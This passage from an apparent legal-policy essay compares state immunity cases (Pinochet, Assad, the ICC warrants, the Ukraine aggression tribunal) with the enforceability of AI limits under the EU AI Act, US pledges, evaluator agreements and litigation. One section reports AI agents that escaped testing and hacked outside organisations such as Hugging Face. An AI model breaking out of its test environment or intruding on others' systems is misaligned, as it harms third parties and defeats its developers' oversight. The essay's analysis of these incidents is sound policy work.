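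This date excluded most of the dictatorship. Extradition law also required the conduct to have been a crime in the United Kingdom at the time, and torture abroad became a UK crime only in September 1988. Of the 32 charges, little remained except one act of torture in June 1989 and a conspiracy to torture in the regime's last fifteen months. Pinochet kept his immunity for murder because the prosecution had given no reason to remove it. In March 2000 the home secretary sent him back to Chile on health grounds. Chilean judges charged him several times, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

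Browne-Wilkinson's argument is convincing for torture because the treaty and the immunity would otherwise cover the same people. It does not extend easily to genocide or war crimes, because private militias can also commit those, and a ban on these crimes would still have some use even if officials were immune. To remove functional immunity for every international crime, a court needs evidence of a customary rule.

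### Draft article 7

The International Law Commission has been working on the immunity of state officials since 2007. In 2017 it provisionally adopted draft article 7, under which functional immunity does not apply to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture or enforced disappearance. The Commission normally works by consensus, but it adopted this article by 21 votes to 8, with one abstention. The minority argued that the few national judgments on the question did not support such a rule, and that governments could use it for politically motivated prosecutions.

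Governments were divided too. China, Russia and the United States were among those that criticised the article, while some others thought that it went beyond existing law but was a desirable change. The Commission kept the article in its first full draft, completed in 2022, and started a second reading in 2024 after governments had sent comments. It can reconsider the list of crimes during this reading. The 2022 text leaves out aggression, partly because a national court would first have to decide that another state had committed an act of aggression. Several governments have asked the Commission to add aggression since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

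Article 7 would not affect personal immunity. According to the French judges who ruled on the arrest of Bashar al-Assad, the drafting committee again adopted an article in 2024 that gives the three highest office-holders immunity with no exceptions. The Commission's articles are not themselves binding, but judges often cite them as evidence of custom. A text adopted over strong opposition is weaker evidence than one with broad acceptance among states.

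### The French rulings of July 2025

On 25 July 2025 France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, decided one case on each kind of immunity.

The first concerned sarin attacks near Damascus in August 2013. In November 2023, while Assad was still president of Syria, French investigating judges issued a warrant for his arrest for complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the warrant, reasoning that gassing one's own population is not part of a head of state's normal functions. It added that Syria would never prosecute Assad or waive his immunity, and that no international court had jurisdiction.

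The Cour de cassation's *Ruling no. 685 B+R* (2025) annulled the warrant. The court held that personal immunity covers both private and official acts, so it does not matter whether using chemical weapons is a function of the state. It also did not matter whether France still recognised Assad as president, because otherwise any government could expose a foreign leader to arrest by withdrawing recognition. The judges thought that the International Court's 2012 reasoning, which found no conflict between peremptory norms and state immunity, also applied to personal immunity in criminal cases.

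The timing of the warrant was decisive because the court assessed it as of the day the judges issued it, when Assad was still president. He had fled to Moscow in December 2024, more than seven months before the ruling. The court added that its ruling did not prevent a new warrant, because a former head of state has only functional immunity, which no longer applies to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

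That last point came from the second case, about Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank. French judges had charged him with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes for allegedly helping to finance Assad's government. The Cour de cassation dismissed his appeal in *Ruling no. 684 B+R* (2025). The human rights group FIDH (2025), a civil party in Mayaleh's case, called this decision a landmark and the one on Assad disappointing. Together, the two decisions left Assad without either immunity, as the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre explains. Investigating judges issued a new warrant for him over the sarin attacks within days. They had already issued one in January 2025 over a 2017 bombing in Deraa, according to *Assad trial in France*.

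The two rulings show that the outcome depended little on the rank of the prohibition. Both cases involved the same peremptory norms, and the argument that immunity is merely procedural, which supported Assad's immunity, would have supported Mayaleh's as well. The court treated the two men differently because it thought customary international law had changed for functional immunity but not for personal immunity.

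Its evidence of the change was fairly thin, since it examined the practice of only five states, all European. On personal immunity, Opinio Juris' *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity* (2025) criticises the court for not mentioning evidence from the Second World War. But the best-known examples from that period would not have helped much, because the Allies had taken over Germany's government and could themselves have waived any immunity its leaders had.

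National courts therefore cannot try a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister of another state without that state's consent. They can try former leaders and lower officials for torture if the states concerned are parties to the Convention. For other international crimes, several European courts now agree that functional immunity does not prevent prosecution, but it is too early to say that the rest of the world has accepted this.

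### The International Criminal Court

The fourth route in *Arrest Warrant*, prosecution before an international court that has jurisdiction, avoids the delay. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, under narrow conditions, aggression. Article 27 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, excludes immunity even for serving leaders. States that join accept this for their own officials, but it is less clear whether it also applies to leaders of states that have not joined. The ICC has no police, so a member state has to make the arrest, and arresting such a leader may violate the immunity of a state that never agreed to Article 27.

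The International Criminal Court (ICC) issued its first arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, in 2009. Sudan was not a member of the Court, but the UN Security Council had referred the situation in Darfur to it in 2005. Over the next ten years, al-Bashir continued to visit ICC member states. When he attended an Arab League summit in Jordan in March 2017, the Jordanian authorities let him leave without arresting him.

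In May 2019 the ICC's Appeals Chamber held that Jordan should have arrested Omar al-Bashir. Its narrower reason was that the Security Council had ordered Sudan to cooperate fully with the Court, which put Sudan in much the same position as a member state. Its broader reason was that customary law had never given heads of state immunity before international courts, and that a state making an arrest at the ICC's request is acting for the Court. The Chamber nevertheless reversed the decision to report Jordan to the other member states and the Security Council.

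The narrower reason is more persuasive, because all UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The broader one depends on what the judges assumed at the outset. In 2012 the International Court of Justice assumed that states are immune and asked Italy to prove an exception. The Appeals Chamber assumed that there was no immunity before an international court and looked for state practice that had created such an immunity. There is little state practice on either point, so the initial assumption largely decided the result. The Chamber also did not fully explain how a group of states can set up a court with a power over outsiders that none of them has alone.

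The case against Vladimir Putin depends on the broader reason. In March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for him over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Russia is not a member and would veto any referral by the Security Council, so the Court's jurisdiction comes from Ukraine's consent. The warrant has restricted his travel. He attended a summit in South Africa in August 2023 by video link, which Counsel's *Bringing Putin to justice* says spared the hosts a dilemma. But in September 2024 he visited Mongolia, a member state, and left freely. Mongolia lies between Russia and China and buys almost all its fuel from Russia.

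On 24 October 2024, ICC judges found that Mongolia had broken its duty to arrest Putin and referred the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the meeting of the Court's members. The Assembly can criticise a member but cannot impose a real penalty. Mongolia, which depends on Russia for petrol, therefore had a much stronger reason to let Putin go than to arrest him.

The Court itself is now under pressure. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted nine of its officials *in absentia* in retaliation for the warrants against Russians (EJIL: Talk!'s *Judicial Independence Under Threat* (2026)). The American measures are more dangerous because of the dollar's role in banking. On 9 October 2026, after sanctioning more than a dozen people under a 2025 executive order, the United States put the ICC itself on its sanctions list. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the aim was to cripple "its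 ability to operate", according to Xinhua. A temporary licence lets the Court keep operating for 180 days, until early April 2027, so that its members can address American concerns. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes this as an ultimatum to the Court and its supporters. Three ICC judges are suing the US government over earlier sanctions against them (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

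The American objection concerns consent more than immunity. The US government denies that the ICC can try nationals of the United States or Israel, because neither state has joined the Rome Statute. It therefore rejects the warrant that the Court issued in 2024 for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. The Court answers that it has jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory, whoever commits them. This is a good answer, because states routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their own territory. The American objection, if correct, would also protect Putin, since Russia has not joined the statute either.

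### The Special Tribunal for Ukraine

The ICC can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine but not for the invasion itself. Under the Rome Statute, it cannot prosecute nationals of non-members such as Russia for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case, which Russia can veto (Manke, 2026, in *Realities of War, Ideals of Law*). Ukraine and the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, therefore agreed in June 2025 to establish the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine, which is separate from the planned claims commission. In May 2026, 36 states and the EU created the Tribunal, though many practical issues remained unsettled (Anderson, 2026, in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"*). In November, Ukraine passed a further law to advance it.

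Aggression is a leadership crime, meaning that only people with control over a state's political or military action can commit it. Yet the Tribunal's Statute protects the three most obvious suspects, the serving president, prime minister and foreign minister, until they leave office or their state waives immunity (Articles 24(4) and 25(2)). Until then, the prosecutor may investigate them and submit an indictment, but may not take measures of constraint (Article 24(4)). The pre-trial judge may not confirm the indictment and must suspend the proceedings (Article 23(5)).

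Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister when the invasion began, has no such protection. The Tribunal can try him *in absentia* if Russia refuses to hand him over, but it cannot try Putin this way while he is president. Browne-Wilkinson thought it unacceptable that a former head of state could escape liability for torture while his subordinates went to prison. The Statute allows a similar result temporarily, for a crime that subordinates usually commit on the president's orders.

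Dere (2026), in *Responsibility Affirmed, Trial Deferred*, defends the arrangement. Under Article 4(2) of the Statute, an official position does not relieve anyone of responsibility, which seems to contradict Article 23(5). Dere answers that Article 4(2) concerns the office a person held at the time of the crime, while Article 23(5) concerns the office held when the case reaches the Tribunal. Putin could never plead as a defence that he invaded Ukraine as president, but he cannot stand trial while he is president. Dere thinks this follows from the Tribunal's legal basis, because the Tribunal exercises Ukraine's jurisdiction over its own territory, and neither Russia nor the Security Council has agreed to remove the immunity of Russian leaders.

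This defence explains the text well, but the ICC's jurisdiction over Putin also comes from Ukraine, without the agreement of Russia or the Security Council. If that basis is too weak to remove his immunity before the Special Tribunal, the ICC's warrant is open to the same challenge. The ICC has far more members, but Russia has not consented to either court.

A more practical argument for the compromise is that it avoids setting a precedent. If 36 states can cancel the immunity of Russia's president by agreement, another 36 could set up a tribunal for the president of France. Governments that worry about this may be more willing to join and pay for a court that respects the immunity of serving leaders.

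In June 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had called for a stronger tribunal, one before which personal immunity would not apply, citing the practice of other international tribunals. Uribe Bustamante (2026), in *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts*, criticises the final Statute from a similar position. He thinks lawyers have spent too long asking whether the Tribunal is truly "international" and should instead ask what kind of crime aggression is. Since aggression is among the most serious offences and injures the whole international community, he wants the protection of that community's interests to guide the rules on immunity.

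He is right that the label has become too important. It would be odd if Putin's immunity depended on whether 36 states are enough to make a court international. But his alternative has the same weakness as Italy's argument in 2012. The gravity of aggression explains why states should want a court that can try a serving president, but it does not show that they have given this court that power. The states that created the Tribunal considered that power and withheld it. His criticism is therefore stronger as a case for amending the Statute than as an account of existing law.

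### Delay or prevention

In law, personal immunity only postpones a trial. In practice the result has depended mostly on what happened to the suspect after losing power.

| Former leader | Left office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Augusto Pinochet, Chile | 1990 | arrested in London in 1998, sent home in 2000, died without a conviction |
| Hissène Habré, Chad | 1990 | convicted in Senegal in 2016 |
| Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia | 2000 | sent to The Hague in 2001, died during his trial in 2006 |
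| Charles Taylor, Liberia | 2003 | arrested in 2006, convicted in 2012 |
| Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe | 2017 | died in 2019 without a trial |
| Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | 2019 | jailed at home for corruption, not handed over to the ICC |
| Rodrigo Duterte, Philippines | 2022 | sent to the ICC in 2025 |
| Bashar al-Assad, Syria | 2024 | in Russia, beyond the reach of French warrants |

Milošević, Taylor and Duterte ended up in custody because a new government at home or a host country handed them over. Al-Bashir and Assad also lost their personal immunity, but nobody has surrendered them, and that matters more in their cases than any rule about immunity.

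In 2004, however, a London magistrate refused to issue a warrant for Robert Mugabe's arrest on torture charges because he was a serving head of state. He stayed in power for another thirteen years and died at 95, so his immunity delayed any prosecution for almost the rest of his life. This immunity ends when the suspect leaves office, which gives a leader who expects a trial another reason to stay in power.

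Putin may follow the same course. Russia's constitution lets him remain president until 2036, when he would be 83. An American peace plan of November 2025 also proposed a full amnesty for everyone involved in the war. If its Statute ignored his immunity, the Tribunal still could not arrest him in Moscow, but it could try him *in absentia* now, while witnesses are alive and the governments funding it are still interested. The compromise postpones that judgment until he leaves office, so if he dies as president there will be no trial.

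## Which prohibitions on AI can be enforced today, and against whom

AI companies do not have the immunities that protect Putin and his state. The largest developers have offices, customers and bank accounts in countries with working courts, and anyone with a valid claim can sue them there. The usual obstacle is that no binding rule sets a limit on AI, or that nobody outside the company can enforce it. Immunity is an obstacle again when a government uses the AI.

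The table applies the four conditions of enforcement to the main limits as they stood in early December 2026.

| Limit | Forum | Claimant | Immunity | Executable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans, against companies | regulators and courts | regulators and people affected | none | yes, if the company has money or customers in the EU |
| EU bans, against police in the EU | regulators and courts | regulators and people affected | none in their own country | yes, but national law decides on fines |
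| Pledges to the White House | none | none | none | none |
| Agreements with outside evaluators | courts, for breach of contract | the evaluator | none | uncertain |
| Lawsuit to halt frontier AI | California court | disputed | none | yes, if the claimants win |
| Laws of war, against a foreign army | the victims' home courts | the victims | full | very rarely |

### The EU's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a set of absolute limits that someone can enforce. It originally banned eight practices. Four are harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, social scoring, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The other four concern faces and bodies: scraping photographs indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, and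 live facial recognition by police in public places. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two bans from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

Some of these bans are absolute. A company cannot defend an indiscriminate database of scraped faces by showing that it helps catch murderers. Others leave room for judgment. Police may, under certain conditions, use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack. The ban on intimate images covers any tool built to make them, but it covers a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable result and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Regulators will have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, and developers will argue about their cost.

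The bans also have no special legal rank. The EU added two by ordinary legislation and could repeal the others the same way. Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider each year whether the list needs changing.

Three sets of regulators enforce the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions.

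The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order access to its AI systems. If a company offers to change its conduct, the Office can make that commitment binding. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 700 million. If it ignored an order, the Office could add up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, or about 1.4 million euros, for each day of delay.

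Small and medium-sized enterprises face whichever of these maximums is lower, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A start-up with a turnover of one million euros therefore risks a fine of at most 70,000 euros, and an app that undresses people in photographs is more likely to come from a firm of that size than from Google. Regulators can also order such an app off the market, which would probably hurt its owner more than the fine.

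People affected can take some action themselves. Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets any person or organisation complain to a regulator. The regulator must take the complaint into account but does not have to open a case. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says people can also enforce the new bans directly in court. Since July 2026 consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

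The Act does not entitle victims to compensation, and the fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget. A woman whose colleague has used a banned app on her photograph must rely on national law, such as privacy law or the right to one's image. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and mainly provides compensation for injury and property damage.

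### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 yet. The bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities could enforce them from that August, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which describes supervision as highly fragmented. Many governments missed the deadline for naming national contact points. Seven months after it, in March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had entries for eight of the 27 member states. When the ban on intimate images took effect, the Commission began by sending questions to Google, Apple and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

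The absence of fines is only weak evidence that the bans do not work, because large companies may have avoided the banned practices, which few of them needed. A better test would be whether the bans stop a company that profits from a banned practice and has no assets or customers in Europe to lose.

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police, is close to that. It built its database by scraping billions of photographs from the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than 90 million euros in total under the EU's privacy law. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and was not subject to EU law, and it appears not to have paid. Article 2 of the AI Act also applies to providers in third countries that place systems on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline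 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But American courts do not normally collect another government's fines, so a company without European assets can ignore the order, as Vessia could after it shipped its fertiliser home.

### Agents that escape from tests

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the EU's first big test of enforcement against the leading developers, and it does not involve Article 5.

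Article 5 does not ban building an AI that might escape its developer's control. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but this is a duty to take suitable precautions, not an absolute limit. The duty may not apply to these incidents, because the Act exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and an agent that escapes from a test has arguably not reached the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

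The exemption makes sense for a failed experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less sense for one that breaks into another company's computers. Regulators could argue that the duty to manage risks applies to the model, another version of which may already be on sale. If they lose that argument, Europe's main AI law will not have covered the most alarming incidents of 2026.

By November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and what they had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission's unit for evaluating advanced models has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Members of the public cannot easily push a case forward, because the AI Office's complaint form excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to PPC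 Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A hacked company could still sue the developer under ordinary national law.

### Police and armies under the AI Act

The AI Act binds public bodies as well as companies. If German police scan a crowd with live facial recognition for a reason the Act does not allow, a person they wrongly detain can go to a German court, where Germany cannot claim the immunity of a foreign state. Under EU case law since the 1990s, people can also claim damages from a member state for a sufficiently serious breach of EU rules that protect them. The Commission can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties if the state disobeys its judgment. Each country decides how far regulators may fine its own public bodies, so the Act's maximum fine of 35 million euros may not apply to the police.

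These arrangements do not cover armies and intelligence services, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so lawmakers had limited room to do otherwise. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a system that an army shares with the police is still covered when the police use it.

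This exclusion is a larger gap than the one Tomas faced, because Article 5 does not apply to an army's targeting system at all, while the prohibition of slavery bound Vessia even though no court would hear his case. The laws of war and human rights law still apply to such a system, but they contain no list of banned AI practices like the one in Article 5.

### Pledges and outside evaluators

The most prominent limits on AI in the United States are voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the launch, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them,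 according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The companies later agreed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

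None of these pledges prohibits a particular kind of AI, and no court can order a company to keep them. American consumer law forbids deceiving customers, so a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned might be punished for the false statement, but the law would not make it commission the audit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. California had already passed a binding law on frontier AI in 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general seek up to a million dollars for each violation.

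Outside evaluators give the public better information than a pledge does. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

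Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The two have similar access, but American bank examiners work for agencies with statutory power to inspect banks, order them to stop unsafe practices and remove their managers. METR has no such power, and its access depends on Anthropic's consent, much as the International Court's jurisdiction depends on a state's. If Anthropic broke the agreement, METR might sue for breach of contract, but the public could not. An evaluator's main sanction is a critical report, which can influence customers and legislators but cannot by itself stop the release of a dangerous model.

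### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, a limit that no legislature has enacted. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

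The case meets more of the conditions for enforcement than one might expect of such an ambitious lawsuit. The defendants have no immunity, and most have their headquarters or large offices in California, where a judge can issue an injunction and punish disobedience as contempt of court.

The right to sue is less certain. Since 2004, a private claimant under California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show a loss of money or property. In a 2023 case between doctors and the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court held that an association can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice it is suing over. But it cannot count the cost of the lawsuit. Public Citizen will have to identify staff time that it spent because of frontier AI and would otherwise have spent on something else.

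The harder problem is what "unfair" means. California courts have used several tests, including one that weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Under that test, the companies could point to medical research or mathematical proofs, and a judge would have to weigh these against a disputed probability of catastrophe. The claimants want an absolute limit, but they would have to prove that the harm outweighs the benefits.

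The leaders' warnings help the claimants less than Germany's admission would have helped Ferrini if Germany had not been immune, because Germany admitted that it had broken the law. A chief executive who says that AI might destroy humanity admits only a risk, and no statute sets the level at which that risk becomes unlawful. A judge may well decide that a legislature should set that level. An injunction would also bind only the defendants, so developers in China could continue.

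### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits on AI that are operational and have robust enforcement mechanisms. Their Global Call for AI Red Lines suggested possible limits on AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, among other examples, but left the choice to governments.

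Governments have met often since then but have agreed mainly on voluntary measures. In February 2026 the United States, China, Russia, the EU and dozens of others signed a declaration in New Delhi that MeriTalk describes as non-binding. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. A new UN forum on AI governance met in the summer. It cannot bind anyone, though *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as making progress.

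In September ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, met in North Carolina. Their main text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity and economic growth. All members also endorsed non-binding principles that advise against creating new regulatory agencies. The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterm elections in November, as Uuk reports, but its president expected this to take time.

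With less than a month left, the agreement the Call asked for does not exist, so there is no international rule to enforce and the four conditions hardly matter yet. Meanwhile, two of the groups that organised the Call, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, have signed an open letter asking EU leaders to use every power in the existing AI Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want regulators to be able to check what developers report, since the strictest duties currently rely on the companies' own declarations.

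### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Some of the limits in the Call, such as a ban on mass surveillance, would mainly restrict governments. Anthropic tried to impose two by contract, asking the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security.

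Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

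The government's argument has some force, since an army cannot easily rely on software that a supplier might alter or withdraw during a war. But the power to alter or withdraw the software also makes the supplier's limit effective. If Anthropic cannot change or withhold the model, it has to rely on a court to enforce its limit.

A court would not help much, even if the Pentagon had agreed to the limits. The United States has waived its immunity for contract claims, but a court can normally order it only to pay money for a breach, not to perform the contract. Anthropic would struggle to show that it lost money because the Pentagon put someone under surveillance. The people under surveillance could sue under the Constitution, but they would have to prove that the government had targeted them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers and journalists to a foreign surveillance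 programme because they could not show this.

The government relies on internal control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) keeps commanders and agency heads accountable through a chain of command that ends with the president. This can work well against a disobedient officer, but it offers little protection against a use of AI that the president wants.

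### An AI-assisted strike

Foreign victims are in a worse position. In another invented case, Norland and Vessia are at war, and states have already accepted a peremptory norm against strikes that no human has properly checked. A targeting program marks a bakery in Norland as an ammunition store, a Vessian officer approves the strike after eight seconds, and a missile kills fourteen people. Ana, whose husband was among them, sues Vessia in Norland.

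The deaths occurred in Norland, so the court has jurisdiction, and Norland's civil law lets a widow sue. But under the International Court of Justice's 2012 judgment, Vessia is immune for what its army did in the war, and neither the new norm nor Ana's lack of another remedy changes that.

She would not overcome Vessia's immunity by arguing that the program chose the target and that immunity protects only the decisions of states. Vessia's army adopted the program and fired the missile, and both are uses of military power. And if the strike were not Vessia's act, Vessia would not be responsible for it.

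The program makes only one difference, which is that Ana has a harder time proving the breach. Everyone knew what German soldiers had done at Civitella, but here the breach depends on whether the officer checked the target, and only Vessia's computers have a record of that. The judge decides on immunity before hearing evidence, so Vessia never has to produce the record. A criminal trial of the officer would face a similar difficulty, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who trusted the program believed he was attacking an ammunition store.

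Ana would have a better chance if Norland's courts followed the courts of Brazil or Ukraine, which have refused immunity for wartime acts on their territory. If she won, she would still have to find Vessian property to seize.

The 2012 rule does not cover peacetime harm, and courts have reached different results on peacetime spyware. In 2022 the High Court in London denied Saudi Arabia immunity from a claim by Ghanem Al-Masarir, a dissident who said it had infected his phones in Britain with spyware and caused him psychiatric injury. In January 2026 the court awarded him about £3 million. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected a similar claim against Ethiopia, which had sent the spyware from abroad. The court read the US exception to immunity for torts as requiring the whole wrong to take place in the United States. States can operate most harmful AI remotely, so the American reading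 would leave them immune for much of the damage that AI does.

### Suing the supplier

Ana could instead sue the company that sold Vessia the program. The best precedent is *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. NSO is an Israeli company that sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp sued it in California for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and should share their immunity.

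In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected this defence. It held that an American statute decides which organisations can claim a foreign state's immunity, and that the statute covers states and their agencies but not private contractors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023. A judge found NSO liable in 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. The judge cut the award to roughly $4.4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed again.

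NSO's claim to immunity failed because it was a separate private company, not because spying on journalists is wrong. Its government customers, who chose the targets, would have had a strong claim. Courts in other countries may decide differently. The 2004 UN convention treats an organisation as part of the state to the extent that it is entitled to exercise sovereign authority and is doing so. A company that only sells a program would not qualify, but one whose employees select targets for an army might.

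WhatsApp's case against NSO helped the people under surveillance only indirectly, because WhatsApp was the claimant and received the damages. Journalists at *El Faro*, a Salvadoran newspaper, sued NSO themselves in California. A judge dismissed their case in 2024 because he thought it should be heard in another country, but an appeals court revived it in 2025.

Ana would also have to prove that the program was defective, or that the company knew how Vessia would use it, and the evidence might still be in Vessia. American law protects some military contractors if the US government approved the design. If Vessia's army had written the program itself, she would have no supplier to sue.

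## What the immunity cases teach about designing absolute AI limits

In the invented war between Norland and Vessia, states had accepted a peremptory norm against unchecked AI strikes but had not agreed who could enforce it, so it did nothing for Ana. Governments that negotiate limits on AI could avoid this by agreeing on enforcement at the same time as the limit. The argument for doing so has three premises:

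1. The rank of a rule decides which rule prevails, but not who may judge a breach or make anyone stop.
2. A party accused of a breach rarely agrees afterwards to let someone judge it.
3. Compensation comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

An absolute limit meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe therefore needs a forum, advance consent, access to the evidence and a power to stop the conduct, all agreed at the same time as the limit.

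The International Court of Justice stated the first premise in 2006 and 2012. The second generalises from cases such as those against Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. It has exceptions, since France agreed in 2003 and 2006 to answer cases that other states had already filed, but those disputes concerned criminal investigations, not atrocities. The third premise draws little on the law of immunity. The Distomo families can still wait for compensation, but nobody could collect damages for human extinction. None of the judgments mentions AI, so the conclusion is an inference that someone could reject while accepting every ruling.

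The most doubtful claim is that enforcement must come with the limit. States have usually added it later. They agreed on the International Criminal Court fifty years after the Genocide Convention, and on preventive visits to prisons eighteen years after the Convention against Torture. The international lawyer Simon Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the United Nations. Adding enforcement later may be good enough for AI harms that a society can survive and repair, such as fake intimate images. It fails only if the first disaster leaves nobody able to learn from it. The argument therefore supports advance enforcement for a short list of limits, above all on AI that its developers could not control.

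### Licensing companies

One objection is that the immunity cases concern states, while companies build most advanced AI. A government doesn't need a treaty to bind a company. It can require a licence to train a powerful model, and grant the licence only if the company agrees in advance to admit inspectors and to stop when told to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites two American precedents for this kind of monitoring. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

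This objection is largely right. Frontier AI is also easier to license than most industries because, as Chesterman points out, a few firms in a few countries control the computing power and the model development. But the government that issues the licence can also waive it, and may do so because it fears a rival country will overtake it or because it wants the model for its own army. In January 2025 the United States imposed export controls on the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

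Governments should therefore enforce absolute AI limits against companies mainly through national licensing. A treaty is still useful because it can oblige governments to keep their licensing rules when a rival or an election makes dropping those rules tempting.

### Depth and participation

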